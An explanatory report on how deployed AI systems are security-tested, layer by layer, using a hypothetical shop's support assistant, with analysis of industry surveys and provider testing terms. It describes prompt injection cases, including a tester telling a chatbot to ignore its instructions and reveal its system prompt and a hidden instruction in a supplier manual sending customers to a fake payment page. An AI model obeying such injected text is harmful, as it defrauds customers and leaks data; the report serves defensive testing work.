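# Security testing of deployed AI systems: which layers are tested and which are neglected

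## What are the layers of a deployed AI system, and what counts as testing one?

Security testing of an AI system means attacking it with its owner's permission to find flaws before real attackers do. Deployed AI systems are products already in use, such as chatbots, coding assistants and agents that place orders or send email. Each is built around an AI model, today usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text. The system also includes the code that turns the model into a product, the data that this code reads and writes, connections to other business systems, and the software and machines on which everything runs. An attacker can get in through any of these parts, and testing one part reveals little about the others.

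The parts of a deployed AI system can be sorted into four layers. The model layer is the trained model, including its weights (the numbers that training adjusts), learned behaviour and built-in refusals. The application layer is the code, prompts, interfaces and access rules that turn the model into a product. The data layer is the training data and whatever the running product reads or writes, such as documents and conversation logs. The infrastructure layer is the serving software, frameworks, packages, cloud accounts and hardware that the system runs on.

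### One request through a support assistant

A hypothetical online shop has a customer-support assistant with an ordinary design. The shop rents its model from an AI developer rather than training one, and reaches it over the internet through a programming interface (an API). Many companies do the same, according to *SAIF risk map components*, part of Google's Secure AI Framework. The shop's staff wrote a system prompt, a set of standing instructions sent to the model with every conversation. The returns policy, delivery terms and product manuals are stored in a vector database, which finds passages by similarity of meaning. The shop also keeps past conversations and has given the model a tool that reads and changes customer records.

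A customer logs in and writes that she has moved and wants her order sent to the new address. The request then takes this course:

1. The chat page sends her message to the shop's server, where code checks her login and finds the conversation that the message belongs to. The code is application layer. The server and the cloud account are infrastructure.
2. The code loads her earlier messages from storage, which is data layer.
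3. The code turns the new message into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and asks the vector database for the passages with the nearest embeddings. Back comes a paragraph on address changes after dispatch. Documents and database are data layer.
4. The code joins the system prompt, the earlier messages, the retrieved paragraph, a description of the tool and the new message into one long text. This is application layer again.
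5. The text travels to the AI developer's machines, where serving software feeds it to the model. This is infrastructure, though it belongs to a different company.
6. The model produces its output, which at this point is a tool call: a short structured request for the customer's record. This step is model layer.
7. The shop's code receives the call, checks that the record belongs to the customer who is logged in (if anyone remembered to write that check) and runs it. The record goes back to the model as more text, the model produces a second call with the new address, and the code runs that one too. The tool is an integration, meaning a connection through which a model reads from or acts on another system, and it belongs to the application layer.
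8. The model produces a reply, the code displays it, and the conversation goes back into storage.

Fetching documents and putting them into the model's input, as in steps 3 and 4, goes by the name of retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaks

Step 4 creates a security problem peculiar to these systems, because the shop's instructions, the customer's words and a paragraph from a stored document all go into the same text. The testing company AppSec Labs explains that a model cannot reliably separate instructions from other content, so the application around it has to enforce the difference. Google's *Focus on Agents* describes this mixing of trusted commands with other material as a primary security challenge.

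Prompt injection is text that exploits the weakness to make a model follow an attacker's instructions. In the direct form, the attacker types it. Srivastava, in *OWASP AI Testing Guide (AITG)*, an article for the testing company SecureLayer7, imagines a tester who tells a support chatbot to ignore its instructions, display its system prompt and refund an order without verifying the customer. In the indirect form, the text arrives inside something the system reads, such as a document, a web page or a tool's output, and the user may well be the victim. The attacker in this form is typically someone other than the current user, according to *AI security testing*, guidance from the OWASP AI Exchange, a project of the software security foundation OWASP.

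A jailbreak is user input that gets a model to produce something its developer trained it to refuse. For example, a customer might persuade a shop's AI assistant to give a recipe for napalm. The developer's training has then failed, but the shop's records are as safe as before. If the customer instead gets a refund that the shop's rules forbid, the shop loses money, even though the developer may never have trained the model to refuse such requests.

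Usage is looser than these definitions. OWASP AI Exchange includes jailbreak attempts among the inputs for a prompt injection test, and LatticeFlow AI's copy of Google's framework lists jailbreaks as a possible result of prompt injection. One company's count of prompt injection flaws may therefore include cases that another company would call jailbreaks.

### The four layers in OWASP's guide

OWASP (2025) published version 1 of its *AI Testing Guide* on 26 November 2025, with test cases for the application, model, infrastructure and data layers. Kumar notes in *OWASP AI Testing Guide 2025* that this division closely follows Google's framework. OWASP's public file list for the guide contains 32 test cases.

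| Layer | Parts in the shop's assistant | Test cases | Examples from the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application | Chat page, server code, system prompt, customer-record tool | 14 | Prompt injection, prompt disclosure |
| Model | The rented language model | 7 | Evasion attacks, membership inference |
| Infrastructure | The AI developer's model servers, the shop's cloud account and packages | 6 | Supply chain tampering, plugin boundary violations |
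| Data | Training data, company documents, vector database, stored conversations | 5 | Training data exposure, runtime exfiltration |

(An evasion attack is an input crafted to make a model get its task wrong. Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in the training data.)

The guide lists tests that could be run, so its 14 application tests don't indicate where testers spend their time. It also covers much more than security, because OWASP set out to cover "trustworthiness" in general. Judging by their titles, five of the application tests concern bias, hallucinations, toxic output, over-reliance on AI and explainability. Three of the five data tests concern the diversity of a dataset, harmful content in it, and data minimisation and consent. Only the other two data tests are plainly about information leaks, which is few for a layer that holds every document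 and conversation the shop owns.

Sources disagree about which layer plugins belong to. OWASP puts the test for plugin boundary violations under infrastructure, whereas Google treats tool use as part of the application. This report counts integrations as part of the application layer because the shop's own developers write the tool and decide what it may do, usually in the same code that handles the login, so a reviewer of that code will see both. Curry and Beanish (2025), in *Implementing Secure AI Framework Controls in Google Cloud*, likewise list an agent's permissions among the application controls. Even Srivastava, whose article sets out to explain OWASP's guide, puts plugin integrations under application. Readers who see a figure for "infrastructure flaws" should check which convention its publisher used.

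This report also draws a few other boundaries differently. OWASP puts embedding manipulation under application, but embeddings live in the vector database, which belongs to the data layer here. OWASP puts training data exposure under data, but it counts as a model flaw here because the fault lies in what the model has learned and can repeat. Google groups input and output filters with the model, but a filter the shop writes itself is part of its application. Google's three data components all concern training. Curry and Beanish cover stored conversations by placing prompts and logs under data controls.

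### One flaw in each layer

At the model layer, the rented model may have memorised some of the web pages in its training data. If a customer pastes in the opening of an old forum post, the assistant might continue it word for word, including a stranger's phone number. One way to test for this is what Kumar calls canary insertion: put unique secret strings into the training data, then check whether the finished model ever outputs one. If it does, that proves a leak. Only whoever trains or fine-tunes the model can plant the strings, so the shop, which rents it, has to probe from outside and try to recognise memorised text in the output.

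The application flaw could exist in a product without AI. The shop's server returns a stored conversation when the chat page requests it by number. A customer who changes the last digit in the request receives somebody else's conversation, because the server checks that she is logged in but not that the conversation is hers. Srivastava lists this ownership check among the guide's application tests. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, tells buyers of penetration tests that ordinary web flaws still apply when a company adds AI to an existing product.

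For the data layer, the flaw is a poisoned document. A supplier uploads a product manual with a line that human readers can't see, telling the assistant to send customers to a fake payment page. The vector database returns that passage whenever someone asks about the product. OWASP AI Exchange advises testers to plant such text by the routes a real attacker would have, such as a wiki edit, a shared-drive upload or a comment on a support ticket. They should also let it pass through the system's own import process instead of pasting it into a prompt, which would test only how the model reacts and not whether the document could have got in.

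This flaw involves several layers. The text enters through the data layer, the model follows its instructions, and if the model then calls a tool, the application carries out the harmful action. It counts as a data flaw here because an outsider could write to a store that the system trusts. Another tester could reasonably record the same attack as indirect prompt injection, which OWASP puts in its application category.

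The infrastructure flaw is a model server whose operator has not patched a known vulnerability, listed as a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities). Depending on the vulnerability, an attacker might read customers' prompts as they pass through the server, or steal or alter the model's weights. In the shop's design, the server belongs to the AI developer, so the shop can neither scan nor patch it. If the shop moved to a model on its own machines, it would become responsible for both. Google advises companies that serve their own models to consider the same serving risks as companies that create models. Either way, the shop is still responsible for its cloud account, software packages and access keys.

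### Kinds of testing

Several different activities go by the name of testing, and they would find different flaws among these four.

| Activity | Who tests | For how long | With what access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Testers whom the owner hires | A period fixed in advance | Whatever the owner grants, from an ordinary account up to source code | A report of findings, each with a severity rating |
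| Bug bounty programme | Outside researchers who accept the rules | Open-ended | Usually that of an ordinary user | Individual reports, with payment for valid ones |
| Vulnerability disclosure policy | Nobody by appointment; anyone who comes across a flaw may report it | Open-ended | Usually that of an ordinary user | Individual reports, with or without payment |
| AI red teaming | The developer's staff, outside experts or automated tools | From a single exercise to a continuous programme | From the public chat page to the model without its filters | Examples of harmful or insecure behaviour, often with success rates |

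Penetration tests and bounty programmes each have a scope, which lists the systems and flaw types they cover. In a penetration test, the owner pays particular people to look for flaws for an agreed time, so even a report with few findings is some evidence that somebody looked. A bounty programme pays for results. If no reports arrive about the vector database, it may be sound, or researchers may have been unable to reach it or may not have expected to earn anything there. A disclosure policy is not strictly a test, since it only tells people where to report a flaw and how the vendor will treat them.

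AI red teaming is the vaguest of the terms. It often targets harmful outputs as well as security flaws, so a red team may spend weeks checking whether the model gives instructions for making weapons and never check whether the server exposes users' conversations to other people. OWASP AI Exchange divides testing more clearly into conventional penetration testing, AI security testing (the part of red teaming that simulates attacks on the model) and validation of the model's performance. In validation, testers run the model on inputs with known intended outputs and compare the results. This can reveal that poisoning has permanently altered the model, but it doesn't involve attacking the system. A company that says on a questionnaire that it tests its AI could mean only validation.

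### Whether, where and how deeply

If the shop announces that its assistant has passed a security test, we know that somebody tested it. We need separate evidence to know which layers they tested and how hard they tried in each.

A deployed AI system can pass its tests and still fail in a part that nobody tested. SC Media's *What AI validation actually tests* gives the example of an agent that searches internal documents and has passed its prompt injection tests. The agent still returns classified files to people with no right to see them, because nobody tested whether the retrieval system enforced its access rules.

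The word "layer" needs checking because its meaning varies with the type of system. For agents, OWASP AI Exchange recommends penetration tests across four layers: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure and communication between agents. None of these is a data layer, so a tester could truthfully report that all four were in scope without having opened the vector database. For systems with retrieval, the same guidance lists five layers, from document intake to the final output.

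The depth of a test is harder to judge from outside. In the shop's case, a shallow test of the document store would be to ask the assistant for a confidential file and record that it declined. A deeper test would be to query the vector database directly with different users' credentials and check what it returns. OWASP AI Exchange holds that a database that returns forbidden passages fails this test even if the model declines to use them, because the data has already left the place where it was safe. Under the same guidance, testers should state which layers they tested and to what depth.

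Unlike most ordinary software, an AI system can respond differently to the same input, so a prompt that fails once may succeed the next time. Suppose an injection works in one attempt out of fifty, and that attempts are independent. Twenty attempts would still miss it about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67), and a tester would need 149 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. An attacker with a free account can make that many in an afternoon. This is why OWASP AI Exchange recommends repeating tests and reporting success rates instead of a single pass or fail. It also recommends testing long conversations separately from single messages, because a safeguard that works on the first turn may fail by the tenth.

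NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn't fit* (2026) argues that security testing built for deterministic software fails when applied to AI. That seems right for the model and anything that depends on its output, but it is too sweeping for the whole system. A server that returns the wrong customer's conversation will do so every time, so one request is enough to catch the flaw if the server is in scope.

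## How many organisations test their AI systems at all?

Nobody knows what share of organisations test their AI systems. Estimates from surveys in 2025 and 2026 range from 28% to 95%, mostly because the sponsors questioned different kinds of people and counted different things as a test.

Most of those sponsors also earn money from security testing or security products. HackerOne (2026) runs bug bounty programmes and sells AI red teaming. Cobalt, which published the *State of LLM Security Report 2025* (2025), sells penetration tests. So does Synack, which commissioned the research firm Omdia to run the survey for *95% of Enterprises Prioritize Pentesting* (2026). Pentera (2026) sells software that automates such tests. SandboxAQ, whose survey appears in Help Net Security's *AI is here, security still isn’t*, sells security software. IANS, which worked with the recruitment firm Artico Search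 on the survey in *AI Governance is Advancing While the Attack Surface Expands* (2026), sells research and advice to chief information security officers (CISOs). The World Economic Forum, which published *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026), is the only sponsor that sells nothing of this kind.

| Sponsor | Date and respondents | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HackerOne | January–February 2026; 303 security leaders in six countries, at organisations with revenue of $250 million or more | "Formally test" at least 61% of their AI systems | 66% |
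| IANS | April–May 2026; 113 CISOs | Have conducted "adversarial testing" of their AI systems | 29% |
| Pentera | December 2025; 300 senior security executives at US companies with 3,000 or more employees | "During a penetration test, where do you direct the pentesters to target/test?" | 52% chose "AI ecosystem" |
| World Economic Forum | Published January 2026; 804 respondents in 92 countries | Have "a process in place to assess the security of AI tools before deploying them" | 64% |
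| Cobalt | Early 2025; 450 security leaders and practitioners | Conduct regular security assessments, including penetration tests, of generative AI products | 66% |
| SandboxAQ, in Help Net Security | Published July 2025; 102 senior security leaders in the US and EU | Have carried out a full security assessment focused on AI | 28% |
| Synack | Published March 2026; 200 US security leaders | Average share of the whole attack surface tested each year | 32% |

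Pentera and the World Economic Forum publish their survey questions. The other rows use a paraphrase by the sponsor or a reporter, so the actual questions may have been narrower or broader.

The table includes Synack's 32% only because it is easy to mistake for a testing rate for AI systems. The figure covers everything a company owns that an attacker could reach. Synack's *The 68% Security Coverage Gap* (2026) surveyed the use of AI agents to carry out penetration tests, and it lists AI systems among several kinds of asset that early adopters of these agents prioritise.

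### Why HackerOne and IANS disagree

The sharpest conflict is between the HackerOne and IANS figures. By HackerOne's figures, at least two thirds of organisations formally test some of their AI systems. The share that test at all is probably higher, because the remaining third includes companies that test half of their systems. By IANS's figures, only 29% have done any adversarial testing. IANS had 113 respondents, so sampling error could move its figure by about eight percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the difference.

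Part of the explanation is who answered. HackerOne screened its respondents to make sure that they oversee or contribute to tracking, managing or testing their organisation's AI systems. A company where nobody has that job can't be in the sample, and it is also the company least likely to test anything. HackerOne's respondents were in effect reporting on their own work, too. IANS's CISOs came from a range of industries, revenue bands and company types, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *CISOs say AI risk falls with stronger security programmes*. (Lagonsin gives April and May 2026 as the survey dates but attributes the 29% to an earlier benchmark. IANS reports 113 CISOs in both cases, so it is probably the same survey.)

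The other part of the difference comes from what people mean by "tested". Suppose the online shop from the previous section paid for an ordinary web penetration test that covered its assistant's server, but nobody sent the model a hostile prompt. The shop's security chief could truthfully tell HackerOne that the company formally tests all its AI systems, and tell IANS that it has done no adversarial testing of AI.

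IANS itself uses the term inconsistently. According to its article, 71% of organisations have not yet conducted "adversarial testing", and 37% say it isn't currently a priority. IANS's *CISO data reveals temporary AI risk confidence*, the page that advertises the research, says the same 71% "haven't tested their AI systems at all". This is a much stronger claim, and it would be false for the shop in the example. The article also says that 16% use AI-specific red teaming and adversarial testing. This is lower than the 29% that have conducted adversarial testing, probably because some companies have run such a test once without making it a regular practice.

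All these percentages depend on companies knowing what AI they have, and many don't. None of the 300 executives Pentera surveyed claimed full visibility of the AI systems in use, and 66% said their visibility was limited. Among HackerOne's respondents, only 55% said they fully track AI tools that staff use without approval. IANS found that 60% keep a formal register of approved AI tools, but only 23% periodically audit their inventory. A company that reports testing 61% of its AI systems is counting only the systems it knows about, so the share of all its systems that it tests could be a good deal lower.

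### Cobalt's three figures

Cobalt published three incompatible statements in 2025 about how many organisations test generative AI:

- In the body of its LLM report, 66% of organisations conduct "regular security assessments, including penetration testing" for products that use generative AI.
- A heading in the executive summary of the same report has "only one-third of respondents" conducting regular testing.
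- In the press release for its annual penetration testing report, Cobalt's *Organizations Fix Less Than Half of All Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2025), 95% of firms have performed penetration tests on their LLM web applications in the last year.

The one-third figure in the executive summary looks like a mistake. Directly under the heading that gives it, Cobalt explains that 33% of respondents are *not* conducting regular assessments, which agrees with the 66% in the body. Whoever wrote the heading seems to have left out the "not".

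The 66% and the 95% could both be right. A company that tested its chatbot once in the past year would count towards the 95%, but it may not consider its testing regular. The 95% might also cover only companies that have such an application, while the 66% might cover everyone who answered. Cobalt doesn't say how many people either percentage is based on. The press release is the less careful document, since it also presents a statistic about the severity of individual findings as one about whole tests. If only one of the three figures is used to represent Cobalt's survey, the 66% is the safest.

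Even that figure is weak once Cobalt divides it by industry. Cobalt reports that only 33% in education test regularly, and concludes that the sector overestimates its own security. Its other percentages for education are 100%, 100% and 67%. All four are multiples of a third, as one would expect from three respondents, or perhaps six, so the 33% is very weak evidence about schools and universities.

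### Assessments and scenarios

In the World Economic Forum's survey, 64% of respondents said their organisation had a process for assessing the security of AI tools before deploying them, up from 37% a year earlier. The increase is probably the most encouraging result in any of these surveys. However, the process may not involve testing, as it could be a questionnaire that the vendor fills in or a lawyer reading the contract. The 64% consists of 40% that review their tools periodically and 24% that assess them once. Because the question is about assessment before deployment, a company could be counted in the 64% and never check the tool again after connecting it to its customer records. AB magazine's *Companies strengthen cyber defences* describes the respondents as a mix of senior executives, academics, and leaders from civil society and public-sector cyber security.

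SandboxAQ's 28% is low for a different reason. It counts only companies that have done a *full* assessment focused on AI, so a company that had thoroughly tested only its chatbot might well answer no. In the same survey, 79% of organisations were already using AI in production, according to BetaNews' *Just six percent of CISOs have AI protection in place* (2025).

Pentera's survey got very different answers from the same group of executives depending on the question. When Pentera asked where they direct penetration testers, 52% chose "AI ecosystem". When it asked which AI-related scenarios their red teams or other offensive security programmes test, only 4% said they had not yet added any, which leaves 96%. But the most common scenario, at 72%, was phishing and impersonation written by AI, which is an attack on a company's staff and can be tested even if the company has no AI systems. Prompt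 injection and other manipulation of language models, at 68%, is much closer to what a reader would expect from "AI security testing", and is still 16 points above the share that send penetration testers to the AI ecosystem.

Some of these executives also have a reason to answer yes. In Pentera's survey, 44% said their cyber insurer requires proof of penetration testing of their AI ecosystem. That requirement may well lead companies to test more, but it also gives them an incentive to call whatever they do a test. Thirty percent named unclear testing methods among their main barriers to securing AI, and only 1% chose the description "well-prepared and tested" when asked how confident they were in their defences.

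Most large companies with somebody in charge of AI security probably do some formal security testing of their AI systems. Probably only a minority have had anyone attack an AI system as an adversary would, though the evidence for that is mainly one survey of 113 people.

### What sponsors do with the numbers

Martano, a partner at Artico Search who also advises IANS's clients, told Lagonsin that most data on AI risk comes from vendors and so reflects "the supply side of the equation", whereas the IANS survey gives the buyers' view. IANS did survey buyers, but so did HackerOne, Pentera and Cobalt. The surveys differ in who chose the questions and wrote up the answers, and IANS has its own reasons to tell CISOs that they need advice.

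HackerOne and Cobalt report some of the highest testing rates, even though both sell testing and could benefit from reporting low ones. Their commercial interest is easier to see in how they present the figure. Both describe it as "only" 66%, and HackerOne built its whole announcement around what it calls the "AI Security Gap".

HackerOne calculates this 28-point gap by subtracting the 66% of respondents whose organisations formally test at least 61% of their AI systems from the 94% whose organisations run more AI systems than a year ago. These are different quantities, so the gap doesn't measure untested AI. If every organisation added no AI systems for a year, the 94% would fall to zero and the gap would become minus 66 points, even if testing stayed the same.

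The number can be read charitably as a minimum. At least 28% of respondents must have both added AI systems and tested 60% or less of them, because 94% added systems and no more than 66% could have both added systems and tested more. The real share could be as high as 34%. But HackerOne doesn't explain the number this way, and its *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* defines the gap differently, as the organisations that test 60% or less of their AI systems. By that definition, "more than a third" of security leaders are in the gap. The second definition is better because it at least describes an identifiable group of companies.

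The press release's headline, "89% of Organizations that Lack Testing Report More Frequent AI-Related Attacks", overstates the data. These organisations may test more than half of their AI systems, so "lack testing" is a poor description of many of them. The 89% is the share that reported any AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year, and it does not measure how frequent the attacks were.

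Of all respondents, 84% reported an attack or vulnerability. If the 34% in the gap have a rate of 89%, the rate for everyone else must be about 81%. The two groups have roughly 100 and 200 people, so the difference of around eight points has a margin of error of about eight points. The difference could be real, but the sample is too small to tell.

HackerOne also claims that testing prevents incidents. Organisations that test 91% or more of their AI systems are 16% less likely to report an incident than those that test less, which the company describes as "demonstrating that coverage reduces likelihood". A single survey can't demonstrate that. Organisations that test nearly all their AI systems may simply have fewer of them, which makes testing easier and leaves fewer places where something can go wrong. This fits HackerOne's own data, in which organisations with eight to ten systems reported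 82% more types of attack than those with two. Budget, industry and the quality of the security team could also affect both testing and incidents, and the press release doesn't mention adjusting for any of these factors.

Testing can also increase the number of reported incidents, because HackerOne counts vulnerabilities as well as attacks, and a company that doesn't test may have found no vulnerabilities to report. The true benefit of testing might therefore be larger than 16%, but we can't tell from this survey. Even on HackerOne's figures, about seven in ten of the most thorough testers reported an incident.

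### AI bought from vendors

Many organisations buy their AI as a finished product, so it matters whether the vendor tested it and whether the buyer checked. *AI flaws & supply-chain risks top new pentesting report* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 86% of organisations in Cobalt's 2026 survey of 450 security professionals deploy vendor tools without proof of security testing. In the same survey, 75% ranked third-party software as a top risk.

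The 86% covers vendor tools of every kind, not just AI products. Lagonsin's account also leaves it unclear whether one unproven tool is enough for a company to be counted, which would make 86% unsurprising. Missing proof doesn't mean that no test took place, either, as some vendors test their products and keep the results private. But a buyer with no report can't know whether anybody has tested the product, let alone which layers.

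In Cobalt's 2025 press release, 82% of respondents said that customers or regulators require them to provide assurance about the security of their software. Yet most companies accept tools without proof of testing when they buy them. Perhaps much of the assurance consists of certificates and completed questionnaires, which would satisfy a purchasing department without showing that anyone had tested the product by attacking it.

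### Government surveys

Official statistics avoid the sponsors' commercial interest and usually have better samples. The most relevant come from the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The survey covered a representative sample of organisations between August and December 2025 and found that 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or considering it. Of these, 24% had cyber security practices or processes to manage the risks, which is about 7% of all businesses.

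The survey's published summary gives no testing rate, but if testing counts as one of these practices, at most 24% of the group do it. This is far below HackerOne's 66%, and the samples explain much of the difference. DSIT's includes businesses with fewer than ten staff, and some that are only considering AI and have nothing to test yet. HackerOne's results come from big companies with an AI security function, so they shouldn't be applied to the whole economy.

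An earlier government survey, published as DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey Report*, asked about AI security in more depth. In January and February 2024, interviewers telephoned 350 businesses that were using or considering AI, across nine sectors. According to Stedman, writing for the research company IFF Research, 47% had no specific arrangements for AI-related risks and another 14% had not considered cyber security for AI. These results are nearly three years old, a long time in this field, and they too concern arrangements in general rather than testing specifically.

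For its *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), DSIT also surveyed 50 companies that sell AI security, between November 2025 and January 2026. Penetration testing was among the three services most often offered for almost every theme in the government's codes of practice, so British companies that want a test can buy one. When asked why some clients show little interest, around half of the providers said that clients believe their existing security is enough or underestimate the chance and impact of a breach. Providers have a commercial interest in saying this, but it fits with IANS's finding that 37% of organisations don't treat adversarial testing of AI as a priority.

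### Systems and layers

Nearly all of these surveys count organisations or AI systems. If the online shop hired testers to type hostile prompts into its chat page for a week, it could report that it had formally tested 100% of its AI systems, even though nobody had tested its vector database, customer-record tool or cloud account. No survey in the table would show that these layers had been missed.

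Pentera comes closest to asking which parts of a system are tested, although its list is organised by type of attack. Of its respondents, 68% said they test for the compromise of AI identities or services that have too many permissions or the wrong settings. Such testing would involve the application layer and perhaps the infrastructure. None of the options covers poisoned documents or a database that returns passages to people who shouldn't see them.

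Many companies have more to test than the model itself. In IANS's survey, 74% of AI environments pull in outside data through programming interfaces, third-party plug-ins or servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools and data. Since 71% have done no adversarial testing, at least 45% must have these connections and have done no such testing. IANS doesn't report how many of the other companies tested the connections specifically.

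Two security specialists, Lenny Zeltser and Sounil Yu, set out to collect better data in 2026. In *Benchmark Your AI Security Decisions*, Zeltser wrote that existing surveys cover adoption, incidents and policies, but not which AI assets organisations protect or who makes those decisions. In a version for the training organisation SANS, he wrote that they "rarely" show this. Zeltser and Yu's ten-question survey asks security staff which AI-related assets they consider part of their attack surface, and which of those have at least one dedicated control. They planned to keep it open for a few weeks and then publish the combined answers, but do not appear to have done so by early December 2026.

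Their results would come closer than any so far to a breakdown by layer, but they would still cover protection rather than testing. A company could report in the survey that it restricts access to its vector database even if no one had ever tried to get past that restriction.

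## How is a penetration test of an AI product scoped and carried out?

A penetration test of an AI product goes through the same stages as any other. The owner and the testers list the parts of the system, work out who might attack it and how, and agree what the testers may touch and how much access they will have. The testers then attack, write a report and later check the repairs. A layer can be left out at any of these stages, often unintentionally.

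### Inventory and threat model

The inventory comes first because people can't put a part in scope if they have forgotten it. OWASP AI Exchange instead has the parties define the scope before the testers study the system. That can work if the scope stays open to revision. Otherwise, the test will cover whatever people already had in mind, which for a chatbot is usually the chat box.

In *Two Approaches for Offensive Testing of AI Systems*, the security company LevelBlue asks clients for architecture and data-flow diagrams, the system prompt, details of the model and its provider, tool definitions and a description of the documents available for retrieval. It also asks for a walkthrough with the people who built the system.

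In an inventory of the online shop's support assistant, most people would remember to include the chat page, the server, the rented model, the vector database and the customer-record tool. They might forget the script that imports suppliers' manuals, or the secret key that identifies the shop's server to the AI developer. For retrieval, OWASP AI Exchange says the inventory should include every source of documents, each step that splits, indexes and ranks them, and the rules on who may retrieve what. The software that opens PDF and Office files needs testing too, since it can have ordinary flaws unrelated to the model.

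*AI Security*, by the testing firm Security Research Labs (SRLabs), extends the inventory to agents that a company runs but doesn't sell, such as coding assistants on developers' machines. For example, an agent in a sandbox without internet access may still reach an internal package registry that is connected to the internet. A diagram of the shop's assistant would not show these agents or their connections, even though a hijacked coding assistant could change the code of the shop's assistant.

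The next step is the threat model, a list of who might attack the system, by what route and for what gain. LevelBlue's testers check each part of the system against STRIDE, a scheme with six kinds of threat: spoofing, tampering, repudiation (denying that one did something), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. In the shop's vector database, tampering could mean inserting a manual with hidden instructions, and information disclosure could mean returning internal documents to a customer. For the customer-record tool, elevation of privilege would be a customer getting the assistant to edit someone else's order.

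In the Cloud Security Alliance's *Considerations When Including AI Implementations in Penetration Testing* (2024), the assessment firm Schellman advises clients to start by asking what the worst outcome would be for their particular AI product, then have the testers try to cause it. This is quicker, but it depends on the client's imagination. A client that pictures only a dishonest customer will test the chat page and miss the data layer. OWASP AI Exchange therefore tells testers to list every surface through which outside text can enter and to try prompt injection on each. It also tells them to consider an attacker who never uses the assistant, such as someone who has stolen a backup of the vector database and tries to reconstruct the documents from their embeddings.

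### Who can give permission

Permission separates a penetration test from a break-in, and only a system's owner can give it. A shop that pays to use an AI developer's model can't authorise anyone to attack that model or the developer's servers. HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* is standard wording in which a company promises not to sue good-faith researchers. A company that adopts it likewise can't authorise research on anyone else's AI system, and the promise binds only that company.

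Schellman's advice divides the work the same way. Customers who rent a model from an established developer can leave the security of the API and the external network to that developer. They are still responsible for their access keys, for how their application displays the model's output, and for logging and monitoring. Customers who host a model themselves must also check the controls that protect it from unauthorised access. Those who have trained or fine-tuned a model should have testers examine the training data, possible leaks from it, and the model's resistance to targeted attacks.

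That division is sensible for 2024, but the list for customers who rent omits the documents and tools that a customer connects to the model, which the shop also needs to have tested. The AI developer can't test those because it has never seen the shop's database. If the shop takes the advice to mean that the provider handles the AI, nobody will test the documents and tools.

Permission to test also depends on the terms of the model and cloud providers. For models, the main documents are Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service*. Anthropic's policy has been in force since 12 November 2026, according to the tracking site ConductAtlas. For cloud accounts, the main documents include Microsoft's rules of engagement for security testing, Google's *Cloud Security FAQ* and AWS's *Vulnerability Reporting*.

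| Provider | What customers may do | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Use its products for security testing of systems they own or have permission to test | No jailbreaking or prompt injection of Anthropic's products without its prior authorisation |
| OpenAI | Evaluate and benchmark models | No "unsolicited safety testing" and no circumventing of OpenAI's safeguards |
| Google, Gemini API | Build applications on the models | No attempts to extract or replicate the models |
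| Google, cloud | Test their own projects without notifying Google | No effect on other customers' applications |
| Microsoft | Try to break out of AI system boundaries in their own tenant (their private area of the cloud) | No extraction of weights or training data, no denial of service, nothing beyond a first proof that a flaw exists |
| AWS | Test their own AWS infrastructure without prior approval | Listed services only |

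Testing the shop's own part of the cloud is therefore fairly simple. Since June 2017, customers of Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, haven't needed Microsoft's approval to test their own resources. Hired testers need explicit written authorisation from the resource owner, and Microsoft doesn't grant it on a customer's behalf. Microsoft advises keeping the paperwork available because its automated abuse detection sometimes flags legitimate tests.

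The rules for models are harder to apply. Suppose a tester uses prompt injection to make the assistant change a stranger's delivery address. The tester has bypassed the shop's rules, but perhaps none of the AI developer's. Anthropic's ban concerns guardrails "established within our products", which may or may not include a shop's system prompt. Its exemption for authorised security testing belongs to a separate rule about breaking into computer systems, so it doesn't settle whether this test is allowed. OpenAI's policy doesn't define "unsolicited", so it is unclear whether the word covers a test that the shop requested but OpenAI did not. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement also bars customers from bypassing "any protective measures or safety mitigations", and a 2025 version of Google's Gemini terms had a similar ban. Microsoft is much clearer, since it expressly encourages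 attempts to bypass restrictions in a system prompt.

A cautious shop would ask its provider for written permission before testing. Anthropic can throttle or suspend an account it suspects of breaking its policy, and Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* gives prompt injection as an example of the behaviour its misuse detection looks for, so a test on the shop's live account could take the assistant offline. Testers should also use invented customer records, because the provider may store test traffic. Amazon's Bedrock service, which offers models from several developers, keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. For most OpenAI models, it keeps traffic flagged by a classifier, which is likely to flag test prompts.

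The shop has to rely on the provider's evidence about the provider's own servers. OpenAI commits to a penetration test of its services at least once a year. Customers can also request a confidential copy of its latest independent audit reports once a year under the services agreement. Those audits assess OpenAI's security policies, procedures and controls, and the shop wouldn't necessarily learn from a good result which layers the penetration testers had attacked.

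### Architecture-led and threat-led tests

LevelBlue sells two types of engagement, and the choice between them largely decides how many layers get attention.

In an architecture-led application test, testers start with the system's design and look for weaknesses in each major component and at each trust boundary, where data passes from a less trusted part of the system to a more trusted one. They report flaws by component, with advice on fixing them. LevelBlue recommends this kind of test for systems that are new or about to go live.

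In a threat-led red team assessment, the testers start with an attacker's goal, such as stealing customer records, and chain several weaknesses together to reach it. For example, they might plant a document in the database, use it to take control of the assistant, and then send data out through a connected email account. The exercise may also check whether the client's security staff notice. The testers then report how the attack progressed, which controls failed and what the defenders missed. LevelBlue recommends this assessment for important systems already in use, and advises many organisations to buy the architecture-led test first and the red team later. LevelBlue would profit from both sales, but the order makes sense because a red team that gets in through an obvious flaw will teach the client little.

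The architecture-led test is better for finding neglected layers, because a red team needs only one path that works. If the red team reaches the customer records through the shop's server on the second day, it may never test the vector database, and its success doesn't show whether the database is safe. But an architecture-led test can miss an attack that combines several minor flaws in different layers.

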